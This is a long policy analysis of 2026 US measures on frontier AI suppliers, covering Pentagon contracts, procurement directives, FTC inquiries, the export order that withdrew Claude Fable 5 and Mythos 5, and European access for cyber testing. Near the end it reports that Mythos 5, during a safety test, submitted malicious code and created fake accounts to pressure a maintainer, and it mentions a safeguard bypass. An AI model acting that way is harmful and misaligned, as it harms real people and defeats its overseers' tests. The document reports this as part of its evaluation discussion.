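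OpenAI's stronger protection is technical. It serves the model only from the cloud, which keeps it off devices such as drones, and runs classifiers meant to check that nobody crosses the red lines. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Google gave up that discretion in its deal with the Pentagon. The day before the deal, more than 580 employees had urged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse it, according to The Next Web, and Google had quietly left a $100 million drone swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review. Google seems unwilling to build a particular weapon but appears to accept that it can't control general access to its models.

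All of these terms apply to the US military's copy of the model, which suggests that companies respond to pressure by selling different versions to different customers. Anthropic built Claude Gov, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military. There is no public sign that Google or OpenAI loosened the models they sell in Europe as a result. Still, a company that has built a looser version for one government can no longer argue that building one is impossible, which may help a European ministry that wants one.

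### The June 5 directive on AI suppliers

In June the president turned the government's position in its dispute with Anthropic into general policy. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) directs the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, but they can grant waivers of up to a year. Agencies must also bring in models from several suppliers, so any one company's refusal would disrupt their work less.

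The president issued the directive under his authority over the executive branch, and it works through procurement. It gives agencies no power over companies that don't sell to them, directly or as subcontractors, and it doesn't cover commercial models used in European offices. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets it as an order to stop doing business with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, interprets the directive similarly and links it to the dispute with Anthropic.

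The directive's text fits Anthropic's case less well than those readings suggest. It targets a company's capability to interfere, and the California court found that Anthropic could not interfere after deployment. Anthropic's two restrictions were promises by the customer. OpenAI is much more able to block a use, because it runs live classifiers on the Pentagon's traffic and can update them. The government may have approved that arrangement, which would satisfy the directive, but the wording gives it grounds to ask for the controls later.

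There is little evidence yet of what the directive itself has changed, since Google had signed and the Pentagon had begun removing Claude before June. It probably matters most for the next negotiation, because every supplier now knows the terms on offer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the directive's commitments to constitutional rights and privacy law were lip service.

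### The "woke AI" order

An earlier measure concerns the content of models' answers, so it is closer to what ordinary European users see. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it opposes, and cites an image model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures.

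The White House budget office issued the procurement guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies have to write the principles into contracts, and a supplier that breaks them and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for its model's removal. Suppliers can largely comply through disclosure, for example by sharing usage policies and model documentation, and they don't have to reveal model weights.

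Like the June directive, the order uses the government's power as a buyer, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It could still affect Europeans indirectly. A large defense contract justifies building a separate version for classified networks, but maintaining another version with different political attitudes for government office workers probably isn't worthwhile. A company that adjusted its main model to win federal business would therefore also change the answers Europeans get.

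There is little evidence that this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in their commercial models in the months after the order, but they also had business reasons to do so, since many of their users complain about slanted answers. A European administration would have trouble telling whether a more cautious answer about, say, gender policy came from the order, the company's own views or ordinary retraining.

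### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law, so its power over companies doesn't depend on government contracts. On August 21, 2025, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies about obeying foreign governments. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) explains that Ferguson relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A company might break it by weakening encryption for a foreign government, or by applying policies written for a law such as the EU's Digital Services Act to users in the United States. According to IAPP's *FTC tackles trans-Atlantic threats to American liberty*, the deception argument is that a company could mislead Americans if it didn't prominently disclose that its content rules were due to a foreign government.

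CyberInsider's *FTC warns tech giants against enabling foreign censorship and surveillance* lists Alphabet, Meta and the EU institutions' main cloud hosts, Microsoft and Amazon, among the recipients of the FTC's warning letters, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The warning protects American users, so it doesn't forbid companies to follow EU rules inside Europe. But it makes adopting a European rule worldwide riskier, and that is often the cheapest way to comply. Over time, this could lead to separate European versions of models, which companies would have less reason to maintain well than their main products. The FTC brought no case with the letters, and no recipient is known to have rewritten a model's limits because of them.

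The FTC's 2026 inquiry could push in the opposite direction. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The legal basis is again the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, applied this time to whether the companies protect their customers.

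Of all these measures, the inquiry could most directly affect the model that Europeans receive. A settlement over consumer safety would normally cover the commercial product, and a company would have little reason to keep the old safeguards for foreigners. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios. No change in behavior has yet publicly followed from the inquiry.

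### Should officials or companies decide which uses are acceptable?

The administration argues that elected leaders and their appointees, not suppliers, are accountable for the use of force. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a Trump-aligned think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In its response to the California ruling, AFPI accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations."

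The best evidence for this view is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. According to him, Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the red lines, and no commander would want to depend on such a call. It is also reasonable to fear that a supplier might train its views into a model, whatever one thinks of Anthropic, because a buyer can test a model's behavior but can't determine its goals from its parameters.

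Anthropic agrees with part of the argument. Amodei wrote on March 5 that operational decisions belong to the military, and that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use. He had offered to help move the department to another supplier. He had also argued in February that fully autonomous weapons need guardrails that "don't exist today," and a manufacturer is well placed to say what its product can't do safely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*, signed by defense and technology leaders, called it a category error to use a tool meant for foreign adversaries against a US company that declined to remove safeguards.

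The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which Lin accepted the department was free to do, but it doesn't justify a boycott that reaches a supplier's unrelated customers. The appeal to elected officials is also weaker when the rule in question is department policy. If Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons, elected representatives would have set the limit that "lawful use" refers to. At present, the standard mostly leaves the limit to the official who wants to use the weapon. OpenAI's approach of accepting the lawful-use standard while keeping control of the safeguards may be the more durable compromise, provided the government doesn't ask for that control as well.

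### What this means for a European defense ministry

Some ministries may welcome a vendor's refusals, but the limits on surveillance that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated cover Americans. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. A German or Danish ministry shouldn't expect either company's limits to stop US agencies from using the same models on German or Danish citizens.

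A ministry that wants to keep its own forces from using a US model for targeting can't rely on the vendor to enforce that limit. The vendor may be unable to see a breach on a classified network, and its terms can change quickly. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during negotiations, and OpenAI rewrote part of its contract within days. The ministry would do better to put the limit in its own military rules and use the contract to back it up. Constantin points out that the AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a dispute in Europe would depend on the contract, with no regulator to appeal to.

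A European ministry that objects to a supplier's refusal has less leverage than the Pentagon had. Anthropic held a contract worth up to $200 million and still refused, and few European ministries will offer more for a language model. The Pentagon could replace Claude quickly because it already had contracts with other suppliers. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found from released documents that it had signed similar deals with Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, alongside Anthropic's. A European ministry can also sign with several suppliers, but if all of them are American, they remain exposed to the same pressure from Washington.

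The Pentagon had a copy of the model that Anthropic couldn't change after delivery. Most European public bodies use a live service instead. A ministry worried that a vendor will tighten its limits, or that Washington will get them loosened, would gain more from holding a fixed version and testing each replacement than from a promise about values. That wouldn't cover every risk. The June order that withdrew two of Anthropic's models used export law, which directly affects foreign customers.

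European arms makers are the most exposed to this pressure. The Pentagon's removal order applies to its contractors, so a European company that builds systems for the US military would have to keep Claude out of that work, even if its own government had chosen Claude for the same task. If Hegseth's wider ban had survived in court, the company would have had to choose between doing business with Anthropic and with the Pentagon.

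## The US order that withdrew two models in June 2026

For almost three weeks in June 2026, no customer anywhere could use Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest publicly available model. The US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, so Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Commerce used export law, which reaches foreign customers, unlike the procurement rules behind the Pentagon's earlier measures against the company. Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards that Anthropic had worked out with US officials and that also applied in Europe.

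### From the June 2 order to the July 1 return

Ten days before the cutoff, President Trump had announced a voluntary scheme for government review of new models. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to design it. They had to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

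Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, before the agencies had finished. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Soon afterwards, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way around the safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one.

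Senior officials learned of this and called Anthropic on June 12. At 5:21 p.m. that day the company received an is-informed letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling an individual company that it needs a license for certain exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties," according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

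Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relented. He allowed a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the ban on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 US institutions got access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

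Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that only US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 so far, and that the company was still coordinating with the US government on access for Project Glasswing's other partners, including foreign ones. Foreign partners no longer needed a license, but they still had to wait for the government before they could use the model.

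### The law behind the letter

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds Commerce gave. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

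Section 744.22 is an odd basis for a ban that covered Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreigner worldwide. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

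In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that section 4817 requires before it classifies something as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the letters, but that doesn't settle whether section 4817 required review and notice.

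The newest part of the order was its treatment of remote access as an export. Someone in Lisbon who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the model stays where it is. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a law professor's analysis written before the letter's grounds were public, separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

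- **The model's weights** (its trained parameters) are the easiest to treat as an export, but they never leave the company. Controlling them would affect mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including the people needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous answers** might count, because the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. But then a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters don't work, which was the point in dispute.
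- **Any use of the running model** is what the order actually covered, and here the law is weakest.

Three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, say that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and they were still on its website in June. In January the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control. A bill that hasn't become law is weak evidence of what existing law means. The opinions matter more, since cloud companies have relied on them for years. Rozenshtein still found the legal framework "facially plausible" and thought the legal case for the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was much weaker.

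On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a US legal software company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built its platform on, and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, before any ruling, and no ruling has become public since. With no order left to cancel, the suit was probably moot, although Lutnick's claim that he could bring the controls back gave Legion an argument for continuing.

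Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon, chose to negotiate with Commerce rather than sue it. The law firm HSF Kramer tells its clients that cooperation may get a company out of such controls faster than a lawsuit. That is probably good advice for a single company, but negotiating also lets Commerce use the same legal theory again without a judge having examined it.

### Whose account of the bypass holds up better?

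Much of what is public about June 12 comes from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic. The officials spoke to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and to Politico, whose reporting IAPP summarizes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic's side comes from its own statements and from reporting by Fox Business and Reuters.

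| | US officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | They told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test of the June 2 order | The government tested Fable 5 and approved its release |
| What the bypass did | It opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 | It found minor flaws that other public models also find |
| The calls on June 12 | They spent hours "begging" the company, which didn't take them seriously | Officials gave no details and wanted Fable 5 taken down within 90 minutes; the company never refused to fix a problem |
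| The letter | A last resort | A misunderstanding, based on a standard that would halt all new releases |

Anthropic has published more evidence about how serious the bypass was. It gave the same task to eight other models, including the small Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration of an attack. *The Anthropic episode*, an opinion piece by the law professor Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that had alarmed them misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has the same abilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

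Still, Anthropic ran those tests itself, and officials may have had information they couldn't publish. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies found the workaround. The Washington Examiner mentioned a separate concern, that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. If true, that access fits the rule on military intelligence much better than the workaround does.

Kessler said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government assesses models independently. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing unit. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards on Fable and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, it's hard to see how CAISI's work justified the order.

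The two accounts of the phone calls conflict less than they seem to. A company asked to pull its main product within 90 minutes would naturally want to see evidence first, and officials who already thought the danger was obvious could have taken a request for it as a refusal.

*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to one official, the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That reason had little to do with Anthropic's safeguards. European governments had to worry about the same weaknesses in their own systems, and they lost access to the model in the meantime.

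The feud with the Pentagon made many people suspect a vendetta, and Hegseth added to that suspicion by celebrating the order. But two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, which counts against a vendetta.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's involvement, and it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said the Amazon method had reached only requests that are probably harmless but that its classifiers block as a precaution. The new classifier widens this safety margin, so Fable 5 began redirecting routine coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8 more often. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms over time.

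From July 1, a programmer in a European ministry was therefore subject to a limit that a US company had agreed with US agencies. Anthropic names no European body among those it consulted about the change. The classifier may have been a sensible precaution, but European governments that found it too strict or too loose had no part in the decision.

Anthropic also committed to giving US agencies early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before broad release. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant safeguard bypasses and misuse, contribute computing power and staff to joint research, and work toward a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

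*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a Reuters report on the letter withdrawing the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models, and report malicious activity. The company presented these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, but Lutnick treated his version of them as conditions and wrote that he could restore the controls if Anthropic fell short. No statute backs the commitments, but Anthropic could lose its foreign market if it breaks them.

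Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to judge how alarming a bypass is. It would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own description, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. A common scale would be useful, though the companies writing it have an interest in keeping models on the market.

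Anthropic objected to the June order's lack of protection against arbitrary decisions, not to government control itself. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, but that there should be protection against arbitrary decisions.

Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. The firm presumes Anthropic did this to comply with the order.

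### Effects in Europe and the Commission's response

Ordinary European users lost little in practice. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few offices can have depended on it, and the older Claude models still worked. A ministry with an automated service built on Fable 5 could have kept it running at lower quality by switching to Opus 4.8.

The loss was more serious for the organizations that used Mythos 5 to defend computer networks. European participants in Project Glasswing, including the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lost access with no notice and no date for getting it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The British government, a close US ally, asked the White House for an exception and was told there was "zero chance."

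The European Commission's first public response was cautious. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the security risks a shared challenge and said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners." Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, reported that the Commission was assessing the effect on European users. The Commission also argued that the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty, and that existing EU cybersecurity and AI laws could help Europe manage such risks itself.

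The European Commission had no power under EU law to restore access to the models. It discussed access with the White House because Anthropic was no longer free to decide whether to offer the models there.

Regnier's word "discriminatory" was apt. As Christakis pointed out, the order sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. It covered a French engineer protecting a hospital network but not a criminal with a US passport.

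### Did the order prove that Washington has a "kill switch"?

European politicians had for some time used "kill switch" to describe a US power to cut off their digital services. Within hours of the order, many of them said Washington had used it. In France, Jordan Bardella on the far right urged support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left spoke of a "digital colony."

The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) makes the same case more carefully. The council points to earlier cutoffs that followed US sanctions, such as Adobe suspending its services in Venezuela in 2019 and a French judge at the International Criminal Court losing access to US digital services. It considers a large or lasting cutoff of ordinary office software and cloud hosting unlikely, but sees the June order as a further step because the order made access to the best models depend on the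 US government's approval. The council also warns that running US services in French data centers wouldn't prevent a shutdown, though it might give France some leverage in negotiations.

Christakis argues that the order was not aimed at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. When it didn't, they needed a legal power that took effect immediately, and no law obviously allowed them to recall an AI model within the US. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to stopping them. Export controls were available, and they apply to foreigners by design. In the 1990s the US similarly used them to restrict strong encryption abroad while leaving Americans free to use it.

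Christakis argues that the US government moved to restrict a powerful model because its safeguards might have failed, and that European authorities with the same warning would also have been under pressure to act.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, agrees that the order was a kneejerk reaction. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than telling some of the country's most profitable companies to shut off their services. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, contrasts the Anthropic order, which named no target, with the targeted US sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, which put the court's access to its Microsoft-hosted email at risk.

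Christakis and Reiners are probably right that the order was not meant to coerce Europe. Coercion requires a demand, and there is no sign that Washington demanded anything of a European government in exchange for access. But by June 26 officials could choose who got Mythos 5 back, and they chose US institutions while allied defenders waited. This is the weak point in Christakis and Reiners' case, because the choice looks less like an accident of export law, even if the aim was still security.

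The power matters even without a bad motive. Lutnick withdrew a product worldwide with one private letter, without publishing his evidence or consulting other departments in a formal review. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argues that every government has now seen how easy this is, even though the controls were temporary.

The argument that such orders hurt the US itself may also get weaker. The June order did so largely because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans and had to cut off both. If US companies learn to check nationality, which Anthropic's revised privacy policy may make easier, a later order could leave American customers untouched and do the US much less harm. European governments should probably worry more about an order of that kind than about the June one.

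### How the US has handled new releases since GPT-5.6

While talks over Fable 5 continued, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked a US company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI began the launch on June 26 with a small group of partners, 20 according to Quartz (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer.

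OpenAI complied but objected in public. It said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners," Cybersecurity Dive reported. CAISI tested the model further, with OpenAI's engineers in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, after European customers outside the first group had waited 13 days.

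A White House official and Lutnick described the process differently. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI permission to proceed, the official replied that "no such permission is required or granted." A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

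The White House official was right about the law, since the June 2 order doesn't require companies to ask. But Kessler's testimony is a better guide to how the process works in practice. When asked how the government could make the next lab come forward, he said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

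The agencies finished their framework in early August, and the companies that reviewed it at the White House agreed to it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry don't know which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

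A US developer that skips this voluntary review breaks no licensing rule, but it risks getting a letter like the one Anthropic received. European governments have no role in the review, and European agencies and companies get early access only if the developer and US officials choose them.

Reiners wrote in October that US controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 summit in June. The thresholds are secret, so this is hard to check from outside, and a European customer waiting for a new model often can't tell whether the company or the US government is holding it back.

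## European access to the strongest models for testing and cyber defense

In May 2026 Lucilla Sioli, who heads the EU's AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that her staff had analyzed Anthropic's Mythos and found "significant capabilities." She confirmed at the same hearing that they had no access to the model, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Their analysis presumably relied on what Anthropic and outside testers had published.

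Published material is a weak basis for judging a model's limits because a model may not behave as it says it would. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real harm, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

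In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree. An agency that only read the policy documents, or only questioned the model, would have missed this behaviour.

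Officials use the word "access" for three things. The first is using a model, for example to find flaws in an agency's own networks. The second is testing a model by trying to break it and finding out what it can do. The third is running those tests before release, while the developer can still change the model or postpone the launch.

Proper testing usually requires the developer's cooperation. Anyone can pay to use the public Fable models and count how often they refuse, but the safeguards block most of the questions that would show what the models could do without them. Testers need access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to learn how much harm Fable could do if its safeguards failed.

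### ENISA's five-month route to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it to a small group of vetted organizations, most of them American, through Project Glasswing. The company considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had comparable tools.

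That reasoning made Europeans more eager for access. In its first month the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, some in software that European banks and governments run, and no EU institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access too. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice.

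Anthropic and the Commission met four or five times that spring. The last meeting was in San Francisco on May 29, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and over the following weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) was the first to report the offer, on June 1.

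ENISA still couldn't use the model. Its spokesperson said the conditions were "still being agreed," and the EU first had to set up a secure way of handling it. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who called this framework the priority. Neither side published the points in dispute. The Next Web guessed that they included where the data would go, whether ENISA could share findings with member states and which systems it could examine.

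Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the US order of June 12 cut off ENISA, among others, while Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept access to Mythos Preview. But an ENISA official had said earlier in June that the agency had no active access, so the order most likely interrupted negotiations rather than work in progress.

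Washington lifted the order on June 30, but Anthropic was still coordinating with US officials on foreign partners. In July, CNBC reported that the labs' partner lists for restricted models would now need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, but Techzine reported in *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* that ENISA did not have that version.

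The order accounts for less than three weeks of the five months. Anthropic took almost eight weeks to make an offer, and another ten weeks passed between the end of the order and the confirmation. Outsiders can't tell how much of those ten weeks was due to Washington and how much to negotiations over terms or European preparations.

### What ENISA may do with it

Anthropic limits ENISA to defensive use of the model. The Commission says that ENISA is "testing" it, but permission for defensive use may not cover full testing. To measure how dangerous a model is, testers have to make it attack something, even if only a simulated network. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said whether ENISA may do that.

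Other terms are also unknown. Glasswing participants paid $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it wrote, but in June it was undecided whether ENISA would pay commercial rates. In September, The Next Web pointed out that neither side had said which configuration ENISA was testing. The configuration matters because results under one set of safeguards may not hold under another.

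The Commission is trying to make the next request for access easier. In July it promised a "European blueprint for structured access," a secure platform on which ENISA and the Commission's research center would test AI for cybersecurity, and a separate EU evaluation capacity that should be working in 2027, according to its *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Techzine gives the end of 2026 as the target for the platform. The British incident is a good argument for building it, since such models need to be tested in an environment they can't get out of. But the platform will be of little use for Mythos-class models unless a developer supplies one. The developer gave ENISA access to Mythos 5 voluntarily, though since August 2 the Commission has had legal power to demand access to models.

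### Why OpenAI was faster

OpenAI took advantage of the standoff in May, when George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks with the Commission, offered access to a new model that could find cyber vulnerabilities. The Commission welcomed the offer before it knew whether ENISA, the AI Office or another department would get the model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). It then received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release on September 3.

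Comparing one week with five months makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because GPT-6 Astra was a public release, while Anthropic has offered Mythos only to selected organizations. If ENISA got the same Astra that ordinary customers could buy, OpenAI gave up little. Still, OpenAI made its offer in May without weeks of pressure, and it had an obvious commercial reason to look like the more cooperative supplier.

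It is also debatable how much ENISA lost by waiting. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sets out the skeptics' case, including that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. If the skeptics are right, ENISA could have done much of the same work with OpenAI's models, and Anthropic had less reason to restrict Mythos so tightly. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already successfully patching flaws with less sophisticated models.

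European companies can also get some of the benefit without direct access. According to Anthropic, Claude Security uses the capabilities of Mythos 5.1 and is available to all Claude Enterprise customers. The product may help a bank protect itself, but a regulator can learn very little about the model from it.

### The UK's early access and its interruption

Leading US labs had long let the UK institute test models before release, which was more access than ENISA wanted. In April the institute published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, which governments without access to the model could at least read. The model solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It was also the first to complete a 32-step simulated takeover of a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos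 can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, which is an important limit on the result.

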